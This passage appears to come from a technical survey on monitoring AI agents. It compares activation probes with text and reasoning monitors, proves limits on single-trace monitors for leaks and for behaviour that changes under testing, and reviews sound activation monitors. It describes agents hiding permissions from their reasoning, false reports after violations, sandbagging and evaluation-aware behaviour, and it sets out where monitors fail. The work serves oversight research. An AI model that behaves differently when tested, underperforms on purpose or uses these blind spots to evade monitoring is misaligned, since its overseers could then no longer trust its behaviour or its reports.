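| At the decision, all cases | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| At the decision, against the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
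| At the decision, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The rows cover different sets of cases, and the reasoning monitor read only some of the cases, so small differences between rows mean little. Just after the reveal, predictions from activations are slightly better than those from either text monitor, and the difference is statistically significant. The forecast is weak because most violations happen at least one turn later, and the agent has not yet sampled the tokens that lead to them.

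"At the decision" means after the agent has written its reasoning and before it writes the command. By then the plan is in the text, and text monitors do as well as the probe. They are better than the probe at telling an unauthorised action from the same action with permission, probably because the permission is in the context. With its threshold set in advance for a 10% false-alarm rate on authorised critical actions, the probe flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of those authorised actions. Developers can use such a probe to trigger a block.

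The probe's clearest advantage at this stage is that reading it takes little computation, about a hundred-millionth of what the agent uses for the turn. The reasoning monitor processes about 4,000 tokens per action, which takes 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's turn.

### When the text leaves something out

Activations should help most when the agent does not write down what drives its behaviour. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this on the false reports that sometimes follow a violation. Just before the report, a probe predicted whether it would be false with an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.786 for the text classifier and 0.656 for the reasoning monitor. In runs where the instructions pressed the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning, the probe reached 0.809, the text classifier 0.777 and the reasoning monitor 0.652.

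Under that pressure, the probe's lead over the reasoning monitor passed a preregistered test, but its lead over the text classifier was within statistical noise. The agent could not hide the tool results, so the classifier could still read much of the evidence in the text. The experiment also tests Property E only indirectly. A judge model decided which reports were false by comparing them with the simulated environment's log, which does not establish what the agent represented internally.

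Some models replace written reasoning with a few vectors that they feed back into themselves, known as latent chain of thought. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, added a hint containing the correct answer to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing the answer the model gave when there was no hint.

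A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistently strong monitor, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Monitors that read the written reasoning could match it on mathematics, where the written steps often failed to support the final answer. All the models were versions of a single base model with a billion parameters, further trained to rely on hints, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

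### What a probe can read

A probe observes much less than the full set of activations. The toy probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gives the activations (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 1.5) the same score of 1.5, so a monitor that receives only the score cannot distinguish them. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the score measures position along one direction and leaves the other 4,095 unobserved. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the activations almost surely identify the text, but one weighted sum of them may not be enough to answer a particular question about it.

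*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) finds that how much a model's activations reveal depends heavily on the model. Its probes predict the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A monitor can already estimate the loss from the output, because a model that gives its top choice a low probability is often wrong. Carmichael therefore measures how well the probe's score correlates with the loss after controlling for the top choice's probability and the length of the activation vector.

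Controlling for confidence lowers the probe's correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 for GPT-2, an early language model. Across 14 models from six families, this control removes 60.3% of the probe's signal on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. A probe can therefore look informative even when much of its signal is already available from the model's output.

The remaining signal varies sharply between models in Pythia, a suite of models of different sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel units within each layer's attention part) have correlations of only 0.100 to 0.106, while the other six range from 0.208 to 0.382. Size alone does not explain the gap, since a model with 1 billion parameters scores 0.246 while those with 410 million and 1.4 billion are both near 0.10.

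The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a correlation of about 0.3 early in training. It later lost most of this signal, even though it ended up predicting text better than the 1-billion-parameter model. Probing other layers did not recover the signal, and neither did replacing the linear probes with small neural networks.

The paper's title overstates these results. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters. Training matters as well, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, but their correlations are 0.313 and 0.093. The study concerns errors in next-token prediction, so a probe for unauthorised actions might still work on a model where this signal is weak. Even so, the results are a good reason to retest a probe on every new model.

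A weak result can also come from too little training data. Carmichael trained a probe on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found that the signal was near the detection limit with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens and reached its normal level above about 540,000. Repeated runs on the smaller amounts agreed closely, so comparing them would not have shown that the probe needed more data.

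## Properties that only a comparison of executions can show

Property D requires the assistant to perform the same whether or not its context suggests that it is being tested. Suppose the assistant pays an invoice without checking the payee's bank details. This run could come from an assistant that checks them only in tests, and so violates Property D, or from a careless one that never checks them, and so satisfies it. In the cloud-bill task, no monitor could judge the agent before the deciding fact reached the model. Here, even a complete record of the run is not enough, because the deciding fact is what the assistant does in another run.

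### Hyperproperties and 2-safety

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the formal theory of such requirements. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. One of the paper's examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the other runs are.

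The standard example is noninterference, a definition of confidentiality that Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982. Some users of a system have high clearance and others have low clearance. Deleting all the high users' commands must not change the outputs that the low users observe. In a deterministic system, two traces prove a violation if only one contains commands from high users and the low users' inputs are the same in both but their outputs differ.

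Clarkson and Schneider extend safety to hyperproperties by replacing the bad prefix with a finite set of prefixes that no compliant system could produce. If k prefixes are always enough to prove a violation, the hyperproperty is k-safety. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, and noninterference for deterministic systems is 2-safety. To collect several prefixes, the observer must be able to reset the system and start a new run.

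For an assistant without randomness, Property D is also 2-safety. Let task(t) be everything the assistant receives in trace t except cues about testing, and let perf(t) be the aspect of its behaviour that must stay the same, such as whether it checks the bank details before it pays. The assistant satisfies Property D if, for all its traces t and t′,

task(t) = task(t′) → perf(t) = perf(t′).

Here is a pair that violates it. The instructions mention a trial account in one run and a live account in the other.

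| Step | Trial account | Live account | Verdict on the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | receives the invoice | receives the invoice | inconclusive |
| 2 | checks the bank details | pays | inconclusive |
| 3 | pays | confirms the payment | violated |

Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A monitor that reads two runs as a single trace can therefore be sound, and it will report any violation they contain. But it can never return "satisfied", because it cannot tell whether it has seen all the runs the system can produce (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, 2019).

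An operator whose assistant behaves randomly might weaken the requirement so that the assistant must only be able to do in a test whatever it does outside tests. No finite set of runs can refute or establish this version, because the assistant might produce the missing behaviour in one more test, or do something new in the next live run. Stucki and colleagues prove that a large class of hyperproperties of the form "for every run there exists another run such that …" is unmonitorable for this kind of reason.

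Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, has nearly the same form as Property D. The evidence for it is a pair of runs on the same task in which the assistant does worse when a low score would benefit it. Such a pair proves that the incentive changed the result, but not that the assistant intended this. A leak between users is a direct case of interference, since the reply to one user must not depend on another user's data.

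### The single-trace impossibility theorem

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a leak that never puts confidential text into an email. A scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. The assistant offers slot 10 if a particular busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 if it is a confidential job interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so each email is acceptable in itself. Property B (no confidential text goes to an unapproved recipient) holds in both runs, even though the choice of slot depends on the interview.

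Their rule is that two runs with the same public inputs and the same authorised view of the private context must disclose the same things. They prove that a single-trace monitor that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. The proof has four steps:

1. The rule only forbids a difference between two traces.
2. A trace never differs from itself, so a system that can produce only one trace satisfies the rule, whatever that trace contains.
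3. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on some trace t. The system that produces only t is compliant, so the alarm is false for that system.
4. A monitor without false alarms can therefore never raise an alarm on any trace, and it misses every violation.

The proof also applies to the formula for Property D. It assumes no limit on the monitor's computing power or on what the trace records.

Step 3 is questionable because it counts an alarm as false whenever some compliant system could have produced the trace. That standard is right for a monitor that has to work on any assistant, but a monitor built for one known assistant may do better. For example, if an audit has shown that an assistant checks bank details in tests and skips them otherwise, an alarm on each of its unchecked payments is correct, though the audit had to compare runs to establish that pattern.

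A monitor can also catch every violation if we tolerate false alarms, for example by blocking all disclosures once the assistant has read anything private. Pandey and colleagues list two other options: auditing the assistant offline with runs from several contexts, or comparing runs during operation. None of the six guardrails they survey compares runs.

In one test, nine language models judged the scheduling example one action at a time. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked something in 3 trials, about as often as it did in a harmless control. All nine blocked an openly unauthorised email in 30 of 30 trials, so they did not simply approve everything. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times.

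### The theorem for random behaviour

A language model that samples its tokens can give different replies to identical inputs, so a difference between two replies does not prove that the hidden context affected them. Pandey and colleagues therefore restate the rule in terms of probability. Given the public inputs and the authorised view, each disclosure must have the same probability under every hidden context.

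Their second theorem shows that no monitor can correctly classify every assistant as safe or leaky if it receives only the public inputs, the authorised view where the system exposes it, and the output of one run. Such a monitor has no access to the hidden context, the assistant's full table of probabilities, or runs from other contexts. For any single observation, there is a safe assistant and a leaky one that both produce it with positive probability, so the monitor is wrong about one of them whether or not it raises an alarm.

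### A limit on average accuracy

Both theorems rule out certainty, but a monitor that makes some errors may still be useful. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) calculates how accurate a single-trace monitor can be on average. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating runs the monitor flags and the share of compliant runs it approves, so a coin toss scores 50%.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of compliant traces and P₁ that of violating traces. Their total-variation distance TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If A is the set of traces that the monitor approves, then

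balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

The best possible monitor reaches this limit by approving exactly those traces that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁.

Suppose compliant assistants skip the bank-details check in 20% of live runs, assistants that violate Property D skip it in 50%, and the monitor has no other useful information. Then TV = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and balanced accuracy cannot exceed 65%. A monitor that raises an alarm on every unchecked payment reaches this limit, because it flags 50% of the violating runs and approves 80% of the compliant ones.

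The same inequality means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − TV, which is 70% here. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, any monitor would miss at least 65% of violations. The best such monitor in this example would flag a random quarter of the unchecked payments and miss 87.5% of violations.

A positive TV does not contradict the impossibility theorem. If 30% of violating runs contain a phrase that no compliant run in the population contains, and the runs are otherwise alike, TV is again 0.3, but a monitor that flags the phrase catches 30% of violations with no false alarms. This result holds only for that population, because another compliant assistant might use the phrase. Xu therefore distinguishes the logical impossibility, which covers all possible systems, from the case TV = 0, which concerns two particular distributions.

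### How language models perform against the limit

Xu tested nine language models as monitors on a task with a known TV. A customer asks for a personal detail, and the reply states either the customer's own value or another customer's. In the basic version, both values come from the same pool of four, and a coin toss determines which belongs to the customer. Replies with and without a leak therefore have the same distribution, and TV is exactly 0. To raise TV to a chosen level, Xu drew the leaked value from the wrong pool in that share of cases. For example, a customer who asked for a delivery address might get the blood type "O+".

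At TV = 0, all nine models scored about 50%, which is the best possible. At TV = 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu calls the shortfall from the limit the oversight gap. Adding one instruction, to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. It made no difference at TV = 0, as the limit requires. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are much weaker than current ones, so the gap may be smaller today, but the limit applies to models of any ability.

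Xu then gave the monitors a replay, which is a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed. If the value stated in the reply changes, the reply depended on data it should not have used. The table gives average balanced accuracy on leaks sampled so that a single run gives no evidence of a leak. The bottom row covers six models.

| What the monitor receives | Without a comparison rule | With the rule |
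| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the second run imagined |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the imagined condition, the models had to predict the second run's output and apply the rule to their prediction. More reasoning about the first run did not replace executing a second one. The models predicted the correct value in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 25% for random guesses from the pool, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen.

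The benefit of a second run varies by property. Xu repeated the experiment for sycophancy, where a model's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. Two runs and the rule gave 83.9% on average, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks and 50% on sycophancy. Xu did not test sandbagging or evaluation awareness and calls them analogies, so the case for applying these results to Property D rests on that property's logical form.

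### How many replays

If the assistant behaves randomly, a monitor has to estimate a difference between two probabilities. Xu proves that detecting a difference of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² replays in each condition. If two coins land heads with probabilities ½ and ½ + ε, the total-variation distance between their sequences of k tosses grows only as ε√k, so any test needs at least on the order of 1/ε² tosses to tell them apart reliably. Comparing the observed frequencies works with that order of tosses.

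For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, but the constant factor also matters in practice. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate needs about 1,600 runs in each condition to tell a 50% rate of checking bank details from a 55% rate, and it needs four times as many if the difference is half as large.

The count assumes that the monitor sees only sampled replies. Clarkson and Schneider show that a probabilistic version of noninterference is still a safety hyperproperty if the system has finitely many states and its traces record the transition probabilities. A monitor with access to the model's internals could therefore compare the next-token probabilities in two contexts, with one pass through the model for each. This would take much less computation than comparing sampled replies. However, almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities a little, so the rule has to allow small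 differences. Performance also depends on whole replies, and there are far too many possible replies to add up their probabilities.

### Choosing what to compare

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why Property D matters to evaluators. If a model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour as a result, the evaluation may no longer indicate what the model will do in deployment.

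Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measure violations as a gap between two matched contexts,

gap = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|,

where S is a safety measure such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. On 2,587 pairs of prompts, one model with 8 billion parameters refused outright in 16.5% of cases when the prompt presented the task as real and in 10.7% when it presented the same task as hypothetical. The pairs cover many different prompts, so they establish an average difference and leave open which individual prompts it affects.

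The choice of which contexts to compare can hide a violation. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% for the original prompts, 13.2% for prompts stating that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% for prompts stating emphatically that the situation was real. An evaluator who compared the two modified versions would find an average gap of one percentage point, while comparing either with the original gives a gap of about five or six.

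*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model whose outputs contain a marker more often when the prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

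The monitor also needs a definition of "the same" behaviour. In Xu's leak experiment, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that flagged any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, they first found a statistically significant leak. They then found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions, and that the signal came from their software counting a word that appeared in different phrasings. Once they compared only the slots and other relevant content, they found no leaks in 80 runs, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

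### Whether activations can replace the second run

Advocates of activation monitors might object that these results concern monitors that read text. Activations encode the context, including cues about testing. Nayan and colleagues trained probes that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.98, even on rewritten prompts for which the models' own classifications were worse than chance.

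A model can represent a test without acting on it. An assistant that recognises every test but behaves the same as it does outside tests satisfies Property D. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of detection, behaviour and controllability across models, and only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a model's internal representation of being evaluated does not necessarily predict how strongly that representation affects its outputs.

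Neither Pandey and colleagues nor Xu tested activation monitors, so how far their theorems apply to such monitors has to be inferred from the proofs. The theorem for deterministic behaviour applies directly, because its traces may contain anything and a trace never differs from itself, even when it includes activations.

The theorem for random behaviour needs a new argument for activation monitors, because it assumes that the monitor has access to neither the hidden context nor the full table of probabilities. Activations can reveal the hidden context, and the last vector gives the next-token probabilities in that context but not in any other. If the table has one row for each hidden context, the activations of one run reveal at most one row, while the property requires all the rows to be equal.

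One run is not enough to determine whether an assistant satisfies Property D. Suppose two assistants are built around the same model, and the observed run mentions a live account. In the first assistant, the surrounding software changes every mention of a trial account to a live account before the model reads it, so the assistant performs the same in both contexts. In the second, the software sends requests that mention a trial account to a different, more careful model. Both assistants produce the same activations and output on the observed run, with the same probabilities. However, the first satisfies Property D and the second violates it, so no monitor that reads only this run can be right about both.

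Xu's bound assumes that a trace consists of a request and a response. Adding activations to the trace can raise TV and can never lower it. If TV rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the limit on balanced accuracy would rise from 65% to 90%. Whether it rises depends on where the runs come from:

- If the compliant and violating runs come from the same model and the monitor already has the complete text, TV stays the same, because the text determines the activations.
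- If the text record is incomplete, or if the runs come from different models, the activations can differ where the recorded text does not, and TV can rise.

Even at TV = 1, the activations of one run would not prove a violation by themselves. Someone would also have to compare runs to find out which activations belong to violating assistants. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), probes did relatively well compared with methods that read only text, but they produced false positives, and the auditors had trouble choosing a suitable set of normal runs for comparison.

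Access to the weights is more powerful than access to one run's activations. Stucki and colleagues show that some unmonitorable hyperproperties become monitorable when the monitor can use knowledge of which traces the system can produce. An operator who has the weights and the surrounding software can use a replay to compute what the assistant would do in the other context.

Researchers can also use activations to create the second run. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) removes a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the activations and compares the results with unmodified runs. Removing the direction did not increase the measured bias in either of the two models, which is evidence that the models were not hiding bias during the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns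 that such a direction may overlap with representations that directly control safety behaviour. If so, the modified run may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to whether the model thinks it is being tested.

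## What a sound monitor over activations would require

A single run can violate Property B (no confidential text goes to an unapproved recipient) or Property E (the assistant never asserts what it internally represents as false). Unlike Property D, neither requires comparing runs, so a monitor that reads one run's activations might give correct verdicts on both. Engineers use "sound" for two different guarantees, and what such a monitor would need depends on which one they mean.

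### Two meanings of "sound"

In runtime verification, a sound monitor never gives a wrong verdict, as Aceto and colleagues define it. In static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, a sound tool is usually one that misses no bugs. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* warns that people sometimes also call a tool sound when every bug it reports is real. The article calls such a tool "complete", but in runtime verification a complete monitor is one that misses no violations.

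Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, gives a definition that covers both uses: an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. If a tool claims that a program contains a certain bug, soundness rules out false positives. If it claims that the program is free of that bug, soundness rules out false negatives. An activation monitor in effect makes a claim with each alarm and another with each action it lets through, so there are two implications to prove:

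- alarm → violation
- no alarm → no violation

Either one is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that always outputs "inconclusive" never raises a false alarm, and *Axiomatizing recursion-free, regular monitors* (2020) has a symbol for it, "end". A gate that blocks every action never lets a violation through. An operator can turn any probe into such a monitor by setting the threshold above its highest possible score, or into such a gate by setting it below the lowest. From here on, a sound monitor is one that gives no wrong verdicts, and a sound gate is one that lets no violation through.

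### Permanent verdicts and changing scores

Formal verdicts are permanent, so once the monitors of Amara and colleagues reach one, they can discard everything else they have stored. But probe scores rise and fall. Suppose a probe scores the first four tokens of an email 3, 1, −2 and −4, and the monitor raises an alarm while the average so far is above 0. The averages are 3, 2, 0.67 and −0.5, so the alarm is on for the first three tokens and off at the fourth. To get a verdict on the email, the developer has to decide which of these moments counts.

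One solution is to make the alarm stay on. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks logical rules against a model's activations. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts from the activations which of 23 elements, such as "threaten" or "payment tools", are present. The system treats an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in a window of recent tokens, which in the paper's experiments usually spans the whole conversation. The rules use only "and" and "or", so when the window spans the whole conversation, a rule that has fired stays fired. A rule containing "not" could stop firing when the negated element appears.

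An alarm that stays on once raised can still be wrong. A single wrong score is enough to flag the whole conversation, and the chance of at least one wrong score grows with the conversation's length, as in Gao's calculation for tasks of ten and twenty steps.

### Five requirements

Suppose that a monitor reads activations and reports that an email violates Property B. The report rests on several assumptions: the server computed the numbers that the developer's analysis assumed, those numbers mean that the text is confidential, and sending such text to this recipient breaks the rule. If any of them can fail, so can the verdict. A monitor or gate over activations therefore needs

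1. a specification over stated predicates,
2. a map from activation vectors to those predicates, with a proved bound on its error,
3. a proof that the bound holds for every input that can reach the model,
4. a serving system that behaves as the analysis assumed,
5. a verdict before the harm.

### A specification over stated predicates

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) identifies the lack of a clear behavioural specification as one of the main difficulties in monitoring systems that learn from examples. For example, nobody can write a formula for what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign. It is easier to specify the behaviour of an assistant that sends emails and pays invoices, because many of the rules concern actions.

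*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that treats a conversation with a language model as a trace. It turns the messages into yes-or-no propositions and checks them against formulas about the past. Written this way, Property A is "whenever the assistant sends something, no revocation has occurred before". The checking is exact once the propositions are fixed, so only a wrong proposition can cause a wrong verdict about the rule.

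The survey also notes that this logic cannot express some requirements, such as a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. The logic has no arithmetic, so the developer would need a special encoding or a richer language. A rule in the simple language can use the predicate "confidential", but it cannot require that the probe behind the predicate be wrong at most 1% of the time. The developer has to show that the probe is reliable with a separate argument.

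Rozenfeld and colleagues write their rules over what the activations represent. Their rule for phishing fires if the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click on something, telling someone to hand something over, or dealing with personal information. Property B has a similar form:

G(send → ¬(confidential and unapproved)).

A precisely stated rule can still cover the wrong behavior. For example, the GAVEL rule against election propaganda fires when the model creates content and the topic is electoral politics. A neutral article on how to register to vote meets both conditions as written, so a sound monitor for the rule would have to flag it.

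### From activation vectors to predicates

Let h(x) be the activations that an input x produces, p(x) the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about x, and g a function that predicts the answer from the activations. The strongest requirement is that g(h(x)) = p(x) for every x. A gate for Property B only requires g to output "yes" whenever the text is confidential. Wrong "yes" outputs block harmless emails but let no violation through.

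A sound monitor doesn't need an exact map either. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) treat a property as a formula with unknowns and solve it again as more observations arrive. Suppose the map can return "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a proof guarantees that every "yes" and "no" is correct. If the recipient is approved, the email complies with Property B whatever the map returns. If the recipient is unapproved and the map returns "unknown", the monitor's verdict is inconclusive and a gate has to block the email.

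Kallwies and colleagues also let the developer state assumptions about the system, which can lead to more definite verdicts. For example, if a file's status cannot change during a run, one definite answer about that status also applies to every later email that attaches the file.

Sometimes the map gives a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. The number is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) shows how an error bound on such numbers carries over to whole formulas. In the paper's logic, "and" and "always" take the minimum of several values, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. If each value is off by at most q, the minimum and maximum are also off by at most q.

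Suppose the assistant has sent three emails to unapproved recipients, and the map gives "not confidential" the values 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The value for "always not confidential" is the smallest of these, 0.7. If the map is never off by more than 0.5, the true value is at least 0.2, so no violation has occurred. If the map can be off by 0.8, the true value could be −0.1, and the monitor has to return "inconclusive".

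The difficulty is getting q. Hoxha and colleagues estimate it by conformal calibration, a statistical method that gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability on new episodes, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. They know the right answers for the calibration episodes because their predicates concern physical quantities, such as the clearance around a robot.

The usual evidence for a language model monitor is an error rate on test data. On nine types of misuse, GAVEL's average balanced accuracy was 96%, with almost no false alarms on harmless conversations written to resemble the misuse. But it flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. These rates differ by a factor of eleven, so a measured rate is a poor guide to the rate for the next population of users, and neither figure is a bound on it.

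### "Confidential" and "represented as false"

Properties B and E have simple formulas but lack the map. In Property B, "confidential" can mean at least two things, and each meaning leads to a different problem.

It may mean that the company has classified the information. A price list can be confidential on Thursday and public on Friday. Unless the change reaches the assistant's context, the observability bound applies, and no map can classify the list correctly on both days.

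It may instead mean that the text reveals certain kinds of facts, such as what a named employee earns. That depends only on the text, so it could in principle be determined from the activations. But a proof needs a correct answer for every possible text, and labelled examples provide answers only for the texts they include. Two maps can agree on every labelled email but disagree about one that gives each salary as a percentage of the director's. Without a definition that covers this email, there is no correct answer for the proof to establish.

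Property E needs two predicates for each statement s: that the assistant asserts s, and that it internally represents s as false. People can label assertions by reading them, but they can't read internal representations this way, so researchers have to create situations where they believe they know what the model represents, for instance by instructing it to lie about something it has just read. A probe trained on such data may instead detect the instruction to lie, the falsehood of the statement, or the unusual tone of the answer.

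The closest existing tools are activation verbalisers, models trained to describe another model's activations in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) surveys several. Activation Oracles accept any question about the activations. StateWitness is built to detect deception and scores a query by how strongly it prefers one of two opposite answers. An operator could ask such a tool whether the payment succeeded and compare the answer with the email the assistant is writing.

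The paper's verbaliser started from the same base model as the model it reads, so the two share many learned associations. The paper does not separate the effect of these associations on the verbaliser's output from the effect of the activations. If payments nearly always succeed, a verbaliser might output "it succeeded" because that is the usual result, and it would then be least reliable on the rare failures that a monitor needs to catch.

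In the paper's framework, an activation monitor can outperform a transcript monitor only on information that is in the activations but not in the input, such as a secret that fine-tuning put into the weights. The false claim about the invoice usually does not involve such information.

A developer could also avoid the problem by defining "represents s as false" as "this probe scores below 0 on s". The map would then be exact and the monitor would be sound for the new property, but it would still be unclear whether that property has much to do with lying. The earliest activation monitors with formal guarantees took this approach and were sound about the activations themselves.

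### Stored patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a way to detect when an image classifier, such as one in a self-driving car, is judging an image unlike any in its training data. The networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive. For each monitored neuron in a layer near the network's output, the method records 1 if the neuron's output is positive and 0 if it is zero.

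The monitor is built after training by running the training images through the network and storing, for each class, the activation patterns of all correctly classified images. The comfort zone of a class consists of its stored patterns and every pattern that differs from one of them in at most γ positions. For example, with three neurons, the single stored pattern 001 and γ = 1, the comfort zone consists of 001, 101, 011 and 000. The monitor warns when a new image's pattern lies outside the comfort zone of the class the network chose.

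Every warning about an unseen pattern is correct, which is why Cheng and colleagues call the monitor sound. But a warning does not show whether the network has misclassified the image. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column of the table is calculated from that figure and the two columns before it.

| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were misclassifications | Misclassifications with a warning |
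| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At every setting, all warnings are correct about the pattern. At γ = 2, more than two thirds of the warnings are for images the network classified correctly, and the monitor misses 84% of the misclassifications.

### Boxes

On-off patterns ignore how active a neuron is, and the data structure that stores them becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores only the smallest and largest value that each neuron takes on the training data. These ranges form a box, and the monitor warns when a new vector falls outside it. The method scales easily because each box needs only 2d numbers for d neurons. If a class's vectors form several groups, each group gets its own box.

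The monitor is built never to reject a correctly classified training input. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that every warning is genuine if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. No finite amount of data can establish convergence. A vector outside a converged box cannot belong to the class, but one inside it may come from something the network has never seen.

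Here is a small example. A network receives two numbers x₁ and x₂, and its two neurons compute

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and n₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Two safe training inputs, (0.5, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.3), produce the activations (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.0) respectively. The box therefore spans 0.2 to 0.4 for n₁ and 0.8 to 1.0 for n₂. A new input, (0.45, 0.35), is close to the first training input but produces (0.1, 0.8), which lies outside the box. If the new input is also safe, the warning is a false alarm.

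*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes such as shifts in lighting caused too many false alarms. Its method enlarges the box before use. For each training input, it computes an interval for each neuron guaranteed to contain the neuron's value for every input within Δ of the training input in each coordinate. The new box encloses all these intervals.

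In the example, let Δ = 0.1. Around the first training input, x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.2 to 0.4. So n₁ lies between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and n₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Around the second input, n₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and n₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The robust box therefore covers n₁ from 0 to 0.6 and n₂ from 0.6 to 1.2, and has nine times the area of the original box. The table shows how both monitors treat three new inputs, the last two of which are unsafe.

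| Input | Activations | Original box | Robust box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.45, 0.35), safe | (0.10, 0.80) | false alarm | no warning |
| (0.60, 0.45), unsafe | (0.15, 1.05) | correct warning | missed |
| (0.90, 0.10), unsafe | (0.80, 1.00) | correct warning | correct warning |

Cheng proves that the robust monitor never gives a warning on an input within Δ of a training input. The activations of such an input lie in the intervals computed for that training input, and the box contains those intervals. The input (0.60, 0.45) differs from both training inputs by 0.15 in its second coordinate, so the theorem does not apply to it. The monitor still misses it because the larger box happens to contain its activations. The theorem rules out one kind of false alarm but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect anything unsafe.

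Evidence of detection came from a race-track experiment, in which the robust monitor reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% while detecting situations such as darkness, construction sites and ice at roughly the same rate. Cheng also found monitors that had no false alarms but gave hardly any warnings, much like the monitor that always outputs "inconclusive".

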